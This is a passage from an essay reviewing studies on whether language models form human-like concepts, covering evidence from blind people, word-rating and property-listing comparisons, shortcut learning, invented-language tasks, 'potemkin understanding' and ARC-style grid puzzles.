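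Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. This doesn't work for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a wolf, a gorilla or a bear differed most in shape from the other two, 63 percent of blind participants chose the gorilla, the only primate, while 70 percent of sighted participants chose the wolf. Fifty-five percent of blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin and 20 percent said scales. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

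*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), written for the British Psychological Society, describes a 2021 follow-up study of colour by Bedny's team. Only half of the blind participants named yellow as a common colour for bananas, while practically all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. The two groups also made similar judgements about objects from an imaginary island, such as green "Enly" gems that its people used for power. The participants could not have memorised the colours of these invented objects, so they must have been applying a general idea of why things have the colours they do. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny argued, contrary to Locke, that conversation conveys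 a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Bright colours served a purpose for only one object in each pair, and all three gave a higher number for that object. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

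On average, a sighted participant's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind participant's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.50 with those of either blind or sighted individuals. A harder test uses only the difference within each pair, which removes whatever the two objects have in common. On this measure GPT-4 correlated at 0.60 with the blind group, but its correlation of 0.23 with the sighted group could have been due to chance. With only 30 pairs these figures are rough, but they suggest that GPT-4 was closer to people who had learned about colour from language than to those who had seen the objects.

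Language even seems to pass on associations that nobody deliberately teaches. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age make the same judgment, though less strongly.

### What blindness cannot show

Similar answers can come from different kinds of knowledge. In *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain* (2020), the neuroscientist Yanchao Bi and colleagues compared how the brains of blind and sighted people represent the colours of objects. Some regions represented these colours only in sighted people, while a region in the left anterior temporal lobe did so in both groups. Bi and colleagues concluded that the brain has at least two codes for such knowledge, one derived from the senses and one derived from language and reasoning.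 A text-only model might have something like the language-based code, but it has no obvious source for the sensory one.

Blind people differ from text-only models, though, because they have bodies and can touch, hear, smell and taste the things that others talk about. Kim and colleagues admit they cannot rule out an explanation that goes back to Locke, that a blind person can connect the word "round" to shapes they have felt but has nothing similar to connect to "white". *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found that blind and sighted people share a great deal of knowledge but differ in details that follow their own experience. When miming a banana, for instance, both might start by peeling it, but sighted people were more likely to go on to eat it or trace its outline.

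The brain also adapts to blindness. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* points out that the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision in sighted people, responds to language in people born blind and may give them extra capacity for it. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025) found that blind and sighted adults differed in how similar they judged pairs of birds, such as a crow and a dove, but the blind adults' brains still responded distinctively to living things. A language model does not start with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning about animals.

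The evidence from blindness therefore counts against the view that a person must perceive a quality to have a useful concept of it. It does not show that a learner with no senses could form equally useful concepts. Harnad can accept all these results, because blind people have learned thousands of words by touching and hearing things.

### How researchers compare concepts

To compare models with people, researchers need tasks that both can do. In the simplest, people rate words on a scale, for example from 0 to 5 for how strongly they experience a thing by smell, and psychologists publish the averages as "norms". In a property-listing task, people write down whatever comes to mind for a word, and coders sort the answers into categories. In an odd-one-out task, like the one with the wolf, the gorilla and the bear, people choose the least similar of three things without being told which features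 to consider. If they keep leaving the same two items together whatever the third is, those two must seem alike to them.

*Representational similarity analysis* uses such answers to compare how two systems organise a whole set of concepts. It asks whether both treat the same pairs of things as similar. Suppose that a person and a model rate three words for taste and smell:

| Word | Person: taste, smell | Model: taste, smell |
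|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 5, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Noodles | 4, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Roses | 1, 5 | 0, 3 |

Each word is now a point on a plane, and the distance between two words is the straight-line distance between their points. For the person, pasta and roses differ by 4 in taste and 3 in smell, so they are √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart. The person's other distances are 1 for pasta–noodles and about 4.2 for noodles–roses. The model's distances are 2 for pasta–noodles, 4 for pasta–roses and about 4.5 for noodles–roses. Pasta and noodles are the closest pair for both the person and the model, but the furthest pair is pasta–roses for the person and noodles–roses for the model.

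The last step is to correlate the two sets of distances by rank. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Here n is 3 and the differences are 0, 1 and −1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A real study does the same with far more words, and 100 words already make 4,950 pairs.

The method ignores the ratings' absolute level. If a second model rated everything one point lower than the person did, all its distances would match the person's and it would score a perfect 1. This is useful when two systems use a scale differently, but a high score does not show that the individual ratings are right.

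People disagree with one another, so no model should be expected to reach 1. The *human ceiling* is the agreement between one group of people and another. Some studies compare individuals instead, which gives lower figures because one person's answers are noisier than a group's average.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used ratings to test which parts of human concepts a model can recover, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The human ratings came from two published collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine a thing is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The two collections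 share 4,442 words.

Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions, with one change, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, four times each. When they asked how much it experienced a word through the senses or through movement, ChatGPT kept answering that it had no biological body, so they asked instead to what extent "human beings" experience the word.

The researchers then tested whether the models' ratings agreed with people's as closely as people's ratings agreed with each other. For each dimension, they correlated the ratings of pairs of people, correlated each run of a model with each person, and tested whether the model-person correlations were lower. Across the four models and the seven dimensions that do not ask about the senses or movement, they found no evidence of lower correlations in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons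 on the senses and 2 of the 20 on movement.

These totals hide a large difference between the models. All six matches on the senses and movement belong to GPT-4, which also matched people on all seven other dimensions, for a total of 13 out of 18. The test is also lenient, because it counts a failure to find a difference as a match, even if one exists. Xu and colleagues had thousands of pairs of people for the Glasgow ratings but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement. Small samples make differences harder to detect, so the models' poor results on the senses and movement are all the more convincing.

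Representational similarity analysis showed a similar decline, but the pattern differed between the two companies' models. The way OpenAI's models organised words was only slightly less like people's on sensory dimensions than on those involving neither the senses nor movement, but much less like people's on movement. Google's models did much worse on both. To explain the results on movement, Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom write about the movements involved in using things, or that such knowledge depends more on having a body. The first suggestion is plausible, since movements such as tying a shoelace are hard to describe in writing.

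Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on text and images, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone. If training on images helped, GPT-4 and Gemini should have improved most on the dimensions most strongly correlated with vision. In people's ratings, how easy a thing is to imagine correlates at 0.69 with how much they experience it by sight, while taste correlates with sight at only 0.01. A dimension's correlation with vision explained about 70 percent of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26 percent of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. The models trained on images also came closer to people on touch, which suggests that knowledge from one sense can carry over to another.

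But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images. It also closed almost the whole gap on taste, where GPT-3.5 had been far off, even though pictures contain little information about taste. Some of the gain must therefore have come from something else, such as GPT-4's size or its training text. Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 they tested as trained only on text. Outsiders know too little about its training to settle this, so its results are weak evidence for what models can learn from either text or images.

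The models are also old. Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in May and June 2023. They report that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, performs about as well as GPT-4, but much stronger models have appeared since.

### Listing properties and rating them

Newer models do well on rating tasks but surprisingly poorly when they have to produce the content themselves. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models both kinds of task, focusing on abstract words such as "justice". The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

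In the first listing experiment, each model gave four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. Coders sorted every answer into one of four categories. The instructions included an example, "sympathy", with one answer from each category: "hug" (something people sense or do), "friends" (social), "joy" (an internal state) and "sun" (a verbal association). Emotions and other internal states made up 32.5 percent of people's answers, and verbal associations made up 26 percent. The shares were 13.5 and 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and under 8 and 48 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

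A model could get these overall shares right and still attach the emotions to the wrong words, so Chlapanis and colleagues looked at each noun separately. For each of the four categories, they correlated the model's shares with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the correlations. The best model reached 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. In a second listing experiment, with 235 other abstract words and different categories, the best score was 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92. The models agreed much more with one another than with people.

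The rating task used 751 nouns and 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and time. Models rated how far they agreed with statements like "I relate this word with human emotion." The best model on this task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.76 against a ceiling of about 0.87. The table shows results for seven of the 21 models.

| Model | Listing, 293 abstract nouns | Listing, 235 abstract words | Listing, 119 concrete words | Rating, 751 nouns |
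|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The word ratings of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model are far closer to people's than those of the 4-billion-parameter version, but the larger model is slightly worse at listing properties of abstract words. Across all 21 models, larger ones were not reliably better at listing properties.

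The different word lists don't explain the contrast, because on 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78 percent of the human ceiling when rating and 32 percent when listing. Asking three of the strongest models for twelve properties instead of four barely helped. Asking them to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing reduced agreement. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but didn't improve GPT-5.4's.

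The maximum of 0.38 applies to finished assistants. Chlapanis and colleagues could test only two base models, which needed extra examples to follow the task and scored 0.41 and 0.45. Each scored higher than its finished version did with the same prompt. Later training may therefore have widened the gap, but most of it was already there. Two Qwen models with vision scored slightly lower than their text-only counterparts. This weakly suggests that adding vision did not help, though the developers may have changed other things between the versions.

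The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The ceiling measures how well one panel of people agrees with another, and a single person would agree with a panel less well. The nouns in the first experiment were English translations of German words that German speakers had originally described. Coding also requires judgement, and when two of the researchers labelled the same properties independently, they agreed only 69 percent of the time. But the second experiment involved no translation, and using the researchers' labels instead of those of the language model that did most of the coding changed the correlations by only about 0.01. Corrections this small would not raise the correlation from 0.38 to 0.9.

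The models do better on concrete words than on abstract ones, but their best score on concrete words, 0.53, is still far below the ceiling of 0.92. The table therefore only partly supports Chlapanis and colleagues' description of the gap as specific to abstract concepts. The models seem to list properties differently from people for both kinds of words, and the difference is larger for abstract ones.

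**The senses and movement.** The ratings also update Xu and colleagues' findings. The strongest models now average between 0.84 and 0.89 on colour, taste and smell, touch, visual form and sound. Even Qwen3 8B, a small text-only model, reaches 0.81. The words and questions differ from those in the earlier study, but text-trained models now seem able to recover how people rate the sensory side of words. Models are still weak on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.12, and larger models within a family do not reliably do better.

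Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for these dimensions inside the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's internal state into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of thing. To find candidate features, they wrote ten sentences ending in each of 425 nouns with a clear sensory, emotional, social or abstract character, removed the noun, and recorded which features were active just before the model would have produced it. They then measured how strongly these features responded to the 751 nouns from the rating task when the model was about to list each noun's properties, and compared the responses with people's ratings.

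For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. One feature in the smaller model responded to edible things and had a correlation of 0.58 with people's sensory ratings. When the researchers asked that model for sensory ratings directly, its answers had almost no relation to people's. So the model contained relevant information that its answers did not reflect, much as Laubrock found with the texts written by people and machines.

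As a check, the researchers held some features at a high value while the smaller model listed properties. Holding a social feature high raised the share of social properties by about 15 percentage points, and holding an emotional one high raised the share of internal states by about 9. This shows that the features can influence what the model writes, but not that it normally relies on them. The features also responded to words outside their category. Since both models come from one family, Chlapanis and colleagues treat the results as exploratory.

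### Studies that found close agreement

Other researchers have found that models' judgements are much closer to people's. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six. From the colour ratings, the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but this gave it no particular advantage in judging colours.

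The models had to receive the colours and sounds as text, such as colour codes and frequencies. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light to mix, so a model could work out some similarities between colours by arithmetic. But the codes don't directly describe how colours look to people, so a model that reproduces the colour wheel has probably learned something from text about how people perceive colour.

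Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used the odd-one-out task on 1,854 everyday objects. From about a billion possible sets of three, they collected 4.7 million answers from ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from words, and Gemini Pro Vision, which worked from pictures. They then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict the answers and found 66, many easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The dimensions resembled those behind people's choices and matched patterns of activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

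These findings are compatible with the wide gap in property listing. Three objects drawn at random might be a hippo, a spoon and a cabbage, and knowing their broad categories helps a lot in judging which are alike. Bedny's blind participants also agreed with sighted people about broad categories, and differed mainly about animals within them, such as which mammals have bare skin. An odd-one-out test using only mammals would be a harder comparison for models, too.

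### Is human-likeness the right test?

A low correlation with other people's answers doesn't prove that someone lacks a concept. Blind and sighted people's sortings of animals by colour correlated at only 0.35, but blind people still have a concept of a polar bear. A test of human-likeness can even penalise correct answers, such as blind participants' answer that sharks have scales. The properties people list for a word also depend on what they find worth mentioning. A doctor and a patient would probably list different properties for "pain", though both know what pain is. A chatbot trained to be informative may list textbook properties of "grief" and omit that people cry at funerals, even though it has learned that too.

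Chlapanis and colleagues give the free lists more weight. They interpret them as evidence that models can recognise the emotional or bodily side of a word when asked about it but, unlike people, do not use it unprompted. That would be a difference in how the concept works, because in ordinary life nobody tells you which dimension to consider. But the listing task cannot distinguish a model that fails to use this information from one that has a different habit of answering.

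High agreement is also ambiguous, because someone who has never smelled a perfume could read a few reviews and rate how strongly people experience it by smell. Xu and colleagues' reworded question can be answered in the same way, since it asks about human beings and not about the model. They reply that the model must still use its own representations to answer, and that these reflect the concepts of the people who wrote its training text. This is a fair defence if the aim is to find out what information language contains, but it is weaker if the aim is to find out whether the model has the concept or only knows what people say about it. Both sets of norms were public before these models appeared, so some of the ratings may also have been in the training data.

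Hauptman and colleagues give an example of a model repeating the kind of thing people say. When they asked GPT-4 why it had chosen a certain number of colours for an instruction manual, its answer began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". GPT-4 had not looked at any manuals. Its number may still have been reasonable, but it gave the explanation a sighted person would give, and we can learn little from it about how the model arrived at its answer.

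Checking whether a system's answers are consistent with one another is more informative. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used several different tasks to estimate how people and models organise the same concepts. People's concepts had much the same structure across tasks, as you would expect if the same concept lay behind all the answers. The models' structures resembled people's on individual tasks but varied more from task to task. These were early models, and the result may not hold for current ones. But Chlapanis and colleagues' models were similarly uneven, performing much better at rating than at listing.

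Using made-up objects, as in Bedny's imaginary island study, may be another way around the problem. Neither blind nor sighted participants had seen or heard of the objects before, so they had to work out the answer from what they understood about colour. The same holds for a model if its training text contains no description of the objects.

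## Tests of whether models can use the concepts they can define

Researchers can keep a model from repeating what it has read by asking about made-up objects. They can also reword a question to remove a giveaway phrase, change the rules of a familiar task, or ask the model to use a concept it has just defined. These tests are useful because a right answer may come from memory or a shortcut, as LOOK-UP's answers about falling objects come from its table, and such an answer is a poor guide to how the system will handle the next question. If a model still does well on these tests, it probably has something more general than a stored answer.

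### Shortcuts

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of common sense, uses sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. If a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, "it" means the roof, but if the last word is "removed", "it" means the tree. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains that language models can choose the roof without knowing what a falling tree does to a house, because their training text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees.

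Two papers from 2019 showed that BERT, an early Google language model, used shortcuts of this kind. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a multiple-choice test in which BERT had to pick the assumption that made an argument work. It scored 77 percent, only three points below untrained people, but words such as "not" often gave away the right option. Niven and Kao added a second version of each question, with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that these words no longer helped. BERT's score fell to about chance.

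Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether BERT could tell when one sentence entails another. They trained it on a standard collection of sentence pairs and then gave it pairs that shared most of their words but differed in meaning. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but BERT usually answered that it did. In the standard collection, sentences with the same words mostly did entail each other, so relying on shared words had caused few errors there. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a shortcut like this cannot explain success that holds up when conditions change, because it fails when the pattern it relies on no longer holds.

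A model may also have seen the test during training, since benchmarks and their answers circulate online, where developers collect training text. One remedy is to write new questions, but doing this by hand is slow, so many researchers now generate them with programs.

### Familiar tasks with new rules

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with one rule changed. In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the 7 and the 2 make 10, so you write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 100. Someone who knows why carrying works can do both sums. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 but much less reliable in base 9. It also did worse on chess openings when the knights and bishops swapped places, and on programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

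GPT-4 still did better than guessing on many of the altered tasks, so it was not just repeating memorized answers. Its skill seemed to be partly general and partly tied to the usual version of each task. People are probably similar. Most adults would take longer and make more mistakes on the sum in base 9, even though they understand addition.

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell why a model fails. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem as well as college students or better. Some problems used strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the letter problems with a shuffled alphabet, which they gave in the prompt. If that alphabet starts "b q d k r" and "b q d" changes to "b q k", then "q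 d k" should change to "q d r", because r follows k. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse.

Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled alphabet adds a difficulty unrelated to analogy. The solver has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list and count along it, which language models of that period did badly. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people. This suggests that GPT-4 could find the analogy but had trouble counting. Lewis and Mitchell's participants, however, solved the problems without code. Whether the result counts as a success depends on whether the question is about GPT-4 alone or with a tool, which is the kind of precision Chen and colleagues ask for.

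These models date from 2020 to 2023, and their scores no longer describe what the best systems can do, though the test methods have remained more useful.

### Invented languages

Success under rules that go against everything in the training text should count as evidence against memorisation, if failure under new rules suggests it. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) based their experiments in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* on this idea. They described fictional languages to models in plain English, without sample output, and designed the languages so that correct answers would look very unlike ordinary writing. They were arguing against a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" claim, which holds that everything a model does comes from patterns close to the surface, such as which words tend to appear together.

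The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, running Qwen3 both with and without written-out reasoning. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. One set of prompts had three conditions. In the baseline, the model wrote an ordinary English story. In the "exposure" condition, the prompt included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, but the model still had to write an ordinary story. In the "use" condition, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the model had to write its story in that language. If models merely echo what is in the prompt, the "exposure" and "use" conditions should have produced similar results. The table shows the median share of a story's letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed any commentary around the story.

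| Model | Baseline | Exposure | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the letter pairs had a small effect, and being told to use them had a very large one.

Other prompts required the model to put a second, irrelevant verb next to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". Verbs that appear close together in English usually have related meanings. When Zimmerman and colleagues added an instruction that the extra verb should have nothing to do with the main verb, every model chose less closely related verbs.

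The hardest prompts involved translating between two invented languages while following 15 or more rules. In one exercise, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so a model that copied the ending would move the event from the past to the future. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, but copying pieces of the prompt would also beat a random string. Copying could not help in a second exercise, where the answers were mainly numbers and punctuation that did not appear in the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama 3 had 0. Qwen3 with reasoning also got some translations exactly right.

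Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 distinctive strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The models are therefore unlikely to have succeeded by relying on memory, and even less likely to have done so by following patterns of neighbouring words, since the correct answers break those patterns. They must have used the content of the instructions in some way.

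The study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Zimmerman and colleagues were looking for proof that models can do this at all, so a model could fail most of the time and still count as evidence. They do not argue that models understand as people do. The result is also weakest for Llama 3, the only base model tested and therefore the most relevant to the effects of pretraining. When told to use the rare letter pairs, it did not use them reliably more often than when it had merely seen them. The better results came from models with further training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the ability came from predicting text.

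The person in Searle's Chinese room at least understands the English rule book, and Zimmerman and colleagues' models behaved as if they understood their rules too. This behavior is inconsistent with the strong parrot claim. But it does not show that the models' words refer to anything outside the text, because every rule in the experiment was about symbols.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

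A student who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can usually recognise a haiku and write one. Examiners rely on this connection because they can ask only a few of the possible questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out when it is sound to infer understanding from a few correct answers, and tested whether that inference works for language models.

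They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that takes a piece of text and returns 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might have. It is small, because people misunderstand things in orderly ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every f in F_h,

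if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose that people hold only three views of the haiku: that it has the pattern 5-7-5, that it has the pattern 5-8-5, or that any three-line poem will do. If they are asked whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, only people with the correct view will say no, so this one question is a keystone. But a model might say no because the poem does not mention a season, and then accept a 4-7-5 poem about snow. Its interpretation is not one of the three human views (F_h), and the question was not designed to detect it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Russian villages that supposedly consisted of painted fronts.

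"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts, and treated a correct definition as initial evidence of understanding. The concepts were 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), nine concepts from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, the model had to judge whether examples fit the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

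The models failed 40 percent of the time at producing examples and 40 percent of the time at editing them. When judging examples, they got just over a quarter wrong. Guessing would get half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 correspond to guessing, and they report a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results, and it halves all three figures to undo it, but only the figure for judging examples had been doubled.

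In one test, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but it failed to apply this scheme when asked to complete a four-line poem about winter. It had to supply the last word of the third line, which described a lonely cat "sitting". The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have worked, but GPT-4o wrote "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

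So GPT-4o had both pieces of knowledge it needed, the pattern and the fact that the words do not rhyme, but failed to combine them. The word it chose sounds rather like "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched the sound of the wrong lines. It also had to write the missing word immediately, while a person would probably try a few words first.

Mancoridis and colleagues then checked whether models' answers were consistent. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later classified them. Across nine models, about 11 percent of the later answers contradicted the earlier ones. The rate was about 32 percent for GPT-4o but less than 2 percent for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. This suggests that inconsistency may not be a permanent feature of language models and that reasoning can reduce it.

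### How much the potemkin results show

The biggest weakness of the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is that it did not measure how often people can define these concepts but fail to use them. The study only gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. The LessWrong post points out that students often memorise definitions for exams without learning to apply them. Its author guesses that people would fail less than 20 to 30 percent of the time.

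Some of the tasks would be hard even for people who know the concept well. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. A model might have to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs for two players with no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto optimal outcomes. Two of the models failed all the game theory tasks of this kind. No model failed more than 27 percent of the time when it had to write a passage that showed two psychological biases and avoided a third. So the overall figure of 40 percent reflects difficulty with constructing complicated examples as well as difficulty with the concepts.

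The questions about biases have a different problem, which is that a model could get one wrong without misunderstanding the concept. The models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether each writer showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three psychologists, so a model marked wrong may just have read an ambiguous post differently.

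These objections narrow the gap but do not remove it. They do not explain why a model would reject its own examples, or why GPT-4o would complete a rhyme with a word it could identify as not rhyming. But all these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer evidence comes from a different kind of test.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver must work out the rule, such as recolouring everything inside a box, and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers. The puzzles need little factual knowledge, so a model gets less help from its training text.

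*PhysiCo*, a test that Mo Yu and colleagues published in 2025, uses similar grids to represent concepts from physics. A drawing for gravity might show blocks near the top of one grid and at the bottom of the next. Models such as GPT-4o and o1 could describe and recognise the concepts in words, but they trailed people by about 40 percentage points when matching them to grids. Showing the models examples or training them further on grids helped little, so the unfamiliar format was probably not the main difficulty.

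Mitchell's group developed ConceptARC, a set of puzzles with ten for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A solver that has a concept should be able to handle it in many forms. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found that people did much better than GPT-4 on these puzzles.

Later models did well enough that the researchers began to ask how the models reached their answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) graded o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on both the grids they produced and the rules they stated in words. Suppose the intended rule is to delete whatever is inside the box, and the thing inside happens to be red in every example. A model that deletes everything red will get the right grid unless something outside the box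 is red too, but its stated rule will reveal the shortcut. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) summarise this line of work as showing that accuracy can hide unintended shortcuts, and that models sometimes find a plausible rule but fail to carry it out.

ConceptARC had been online since 2023, so newer models might have trained on it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program and used it to generate 100 new puzzles for each concept. The eight open models they tested scored an average of 54 percent on the original puzzles and 31 percent on the new ones. Memorization may explain part of the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For instance, the original puzzles usually show a count as separate bars, while the new ones draw the bars on top of the existing picture.

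The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the new test grids right. It did best on "center" (83 percent) and worst on "count" (33 percent) and "same and different" (36 percent). Recognising position seems easier for these models than comparing or counting things.

Each puzzle came with ten test grids, so the results show how consistently a model applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B got all ten grids right on 23 percent of the puzzles, none right on 7 percent, and some but not all right on the remaining 70 percent. If it had always either found the rule or missed it, it would have got all ten right on about 63 percent of the puzzles and none right on the rest. If it had had the same 63 percent chance on every grid, it would have got all ten right on only about 1 percent. The model had usually picked up something about the rule, but not enough to apply it every time.

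Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network that had never seen any text. With about 18 million parameters, it was some 1,500 times smaller than Qwen3.5-27B. After training on 24 examples of each puzzle, it got 77 percent of the test grids right and solved 58 percent of the puzzles completely, more than any of the language models. The comparison is uneven, because the language models saw only three examples and had no special training. But few people would say that this network understands "inside" better than Qwen3.5-27B does, since a high score on one kind of puzzle can come from learning that puzzle well.

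**The potemkin design on 2026 models.** Beger and colleagues combined the two approaches. They took 400 public ARC puzzles and required models to use each rule in five ways besides solving the puzzle normally:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

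GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the normal way. MiniMax M2.5 solved 73 percent and Kimi K2.5 solved 63 percent. But the models passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 produced the right grid but failed every other test. Models also often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

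Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass several tests at once. A model that passes each of five independent tests 85 percent of the time will pass all five only 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Beger and colleagues therefore report the rate expected from chance combinations. The contradictions are better evidence of a real gap because they do not depend on combining separate chances to fail.

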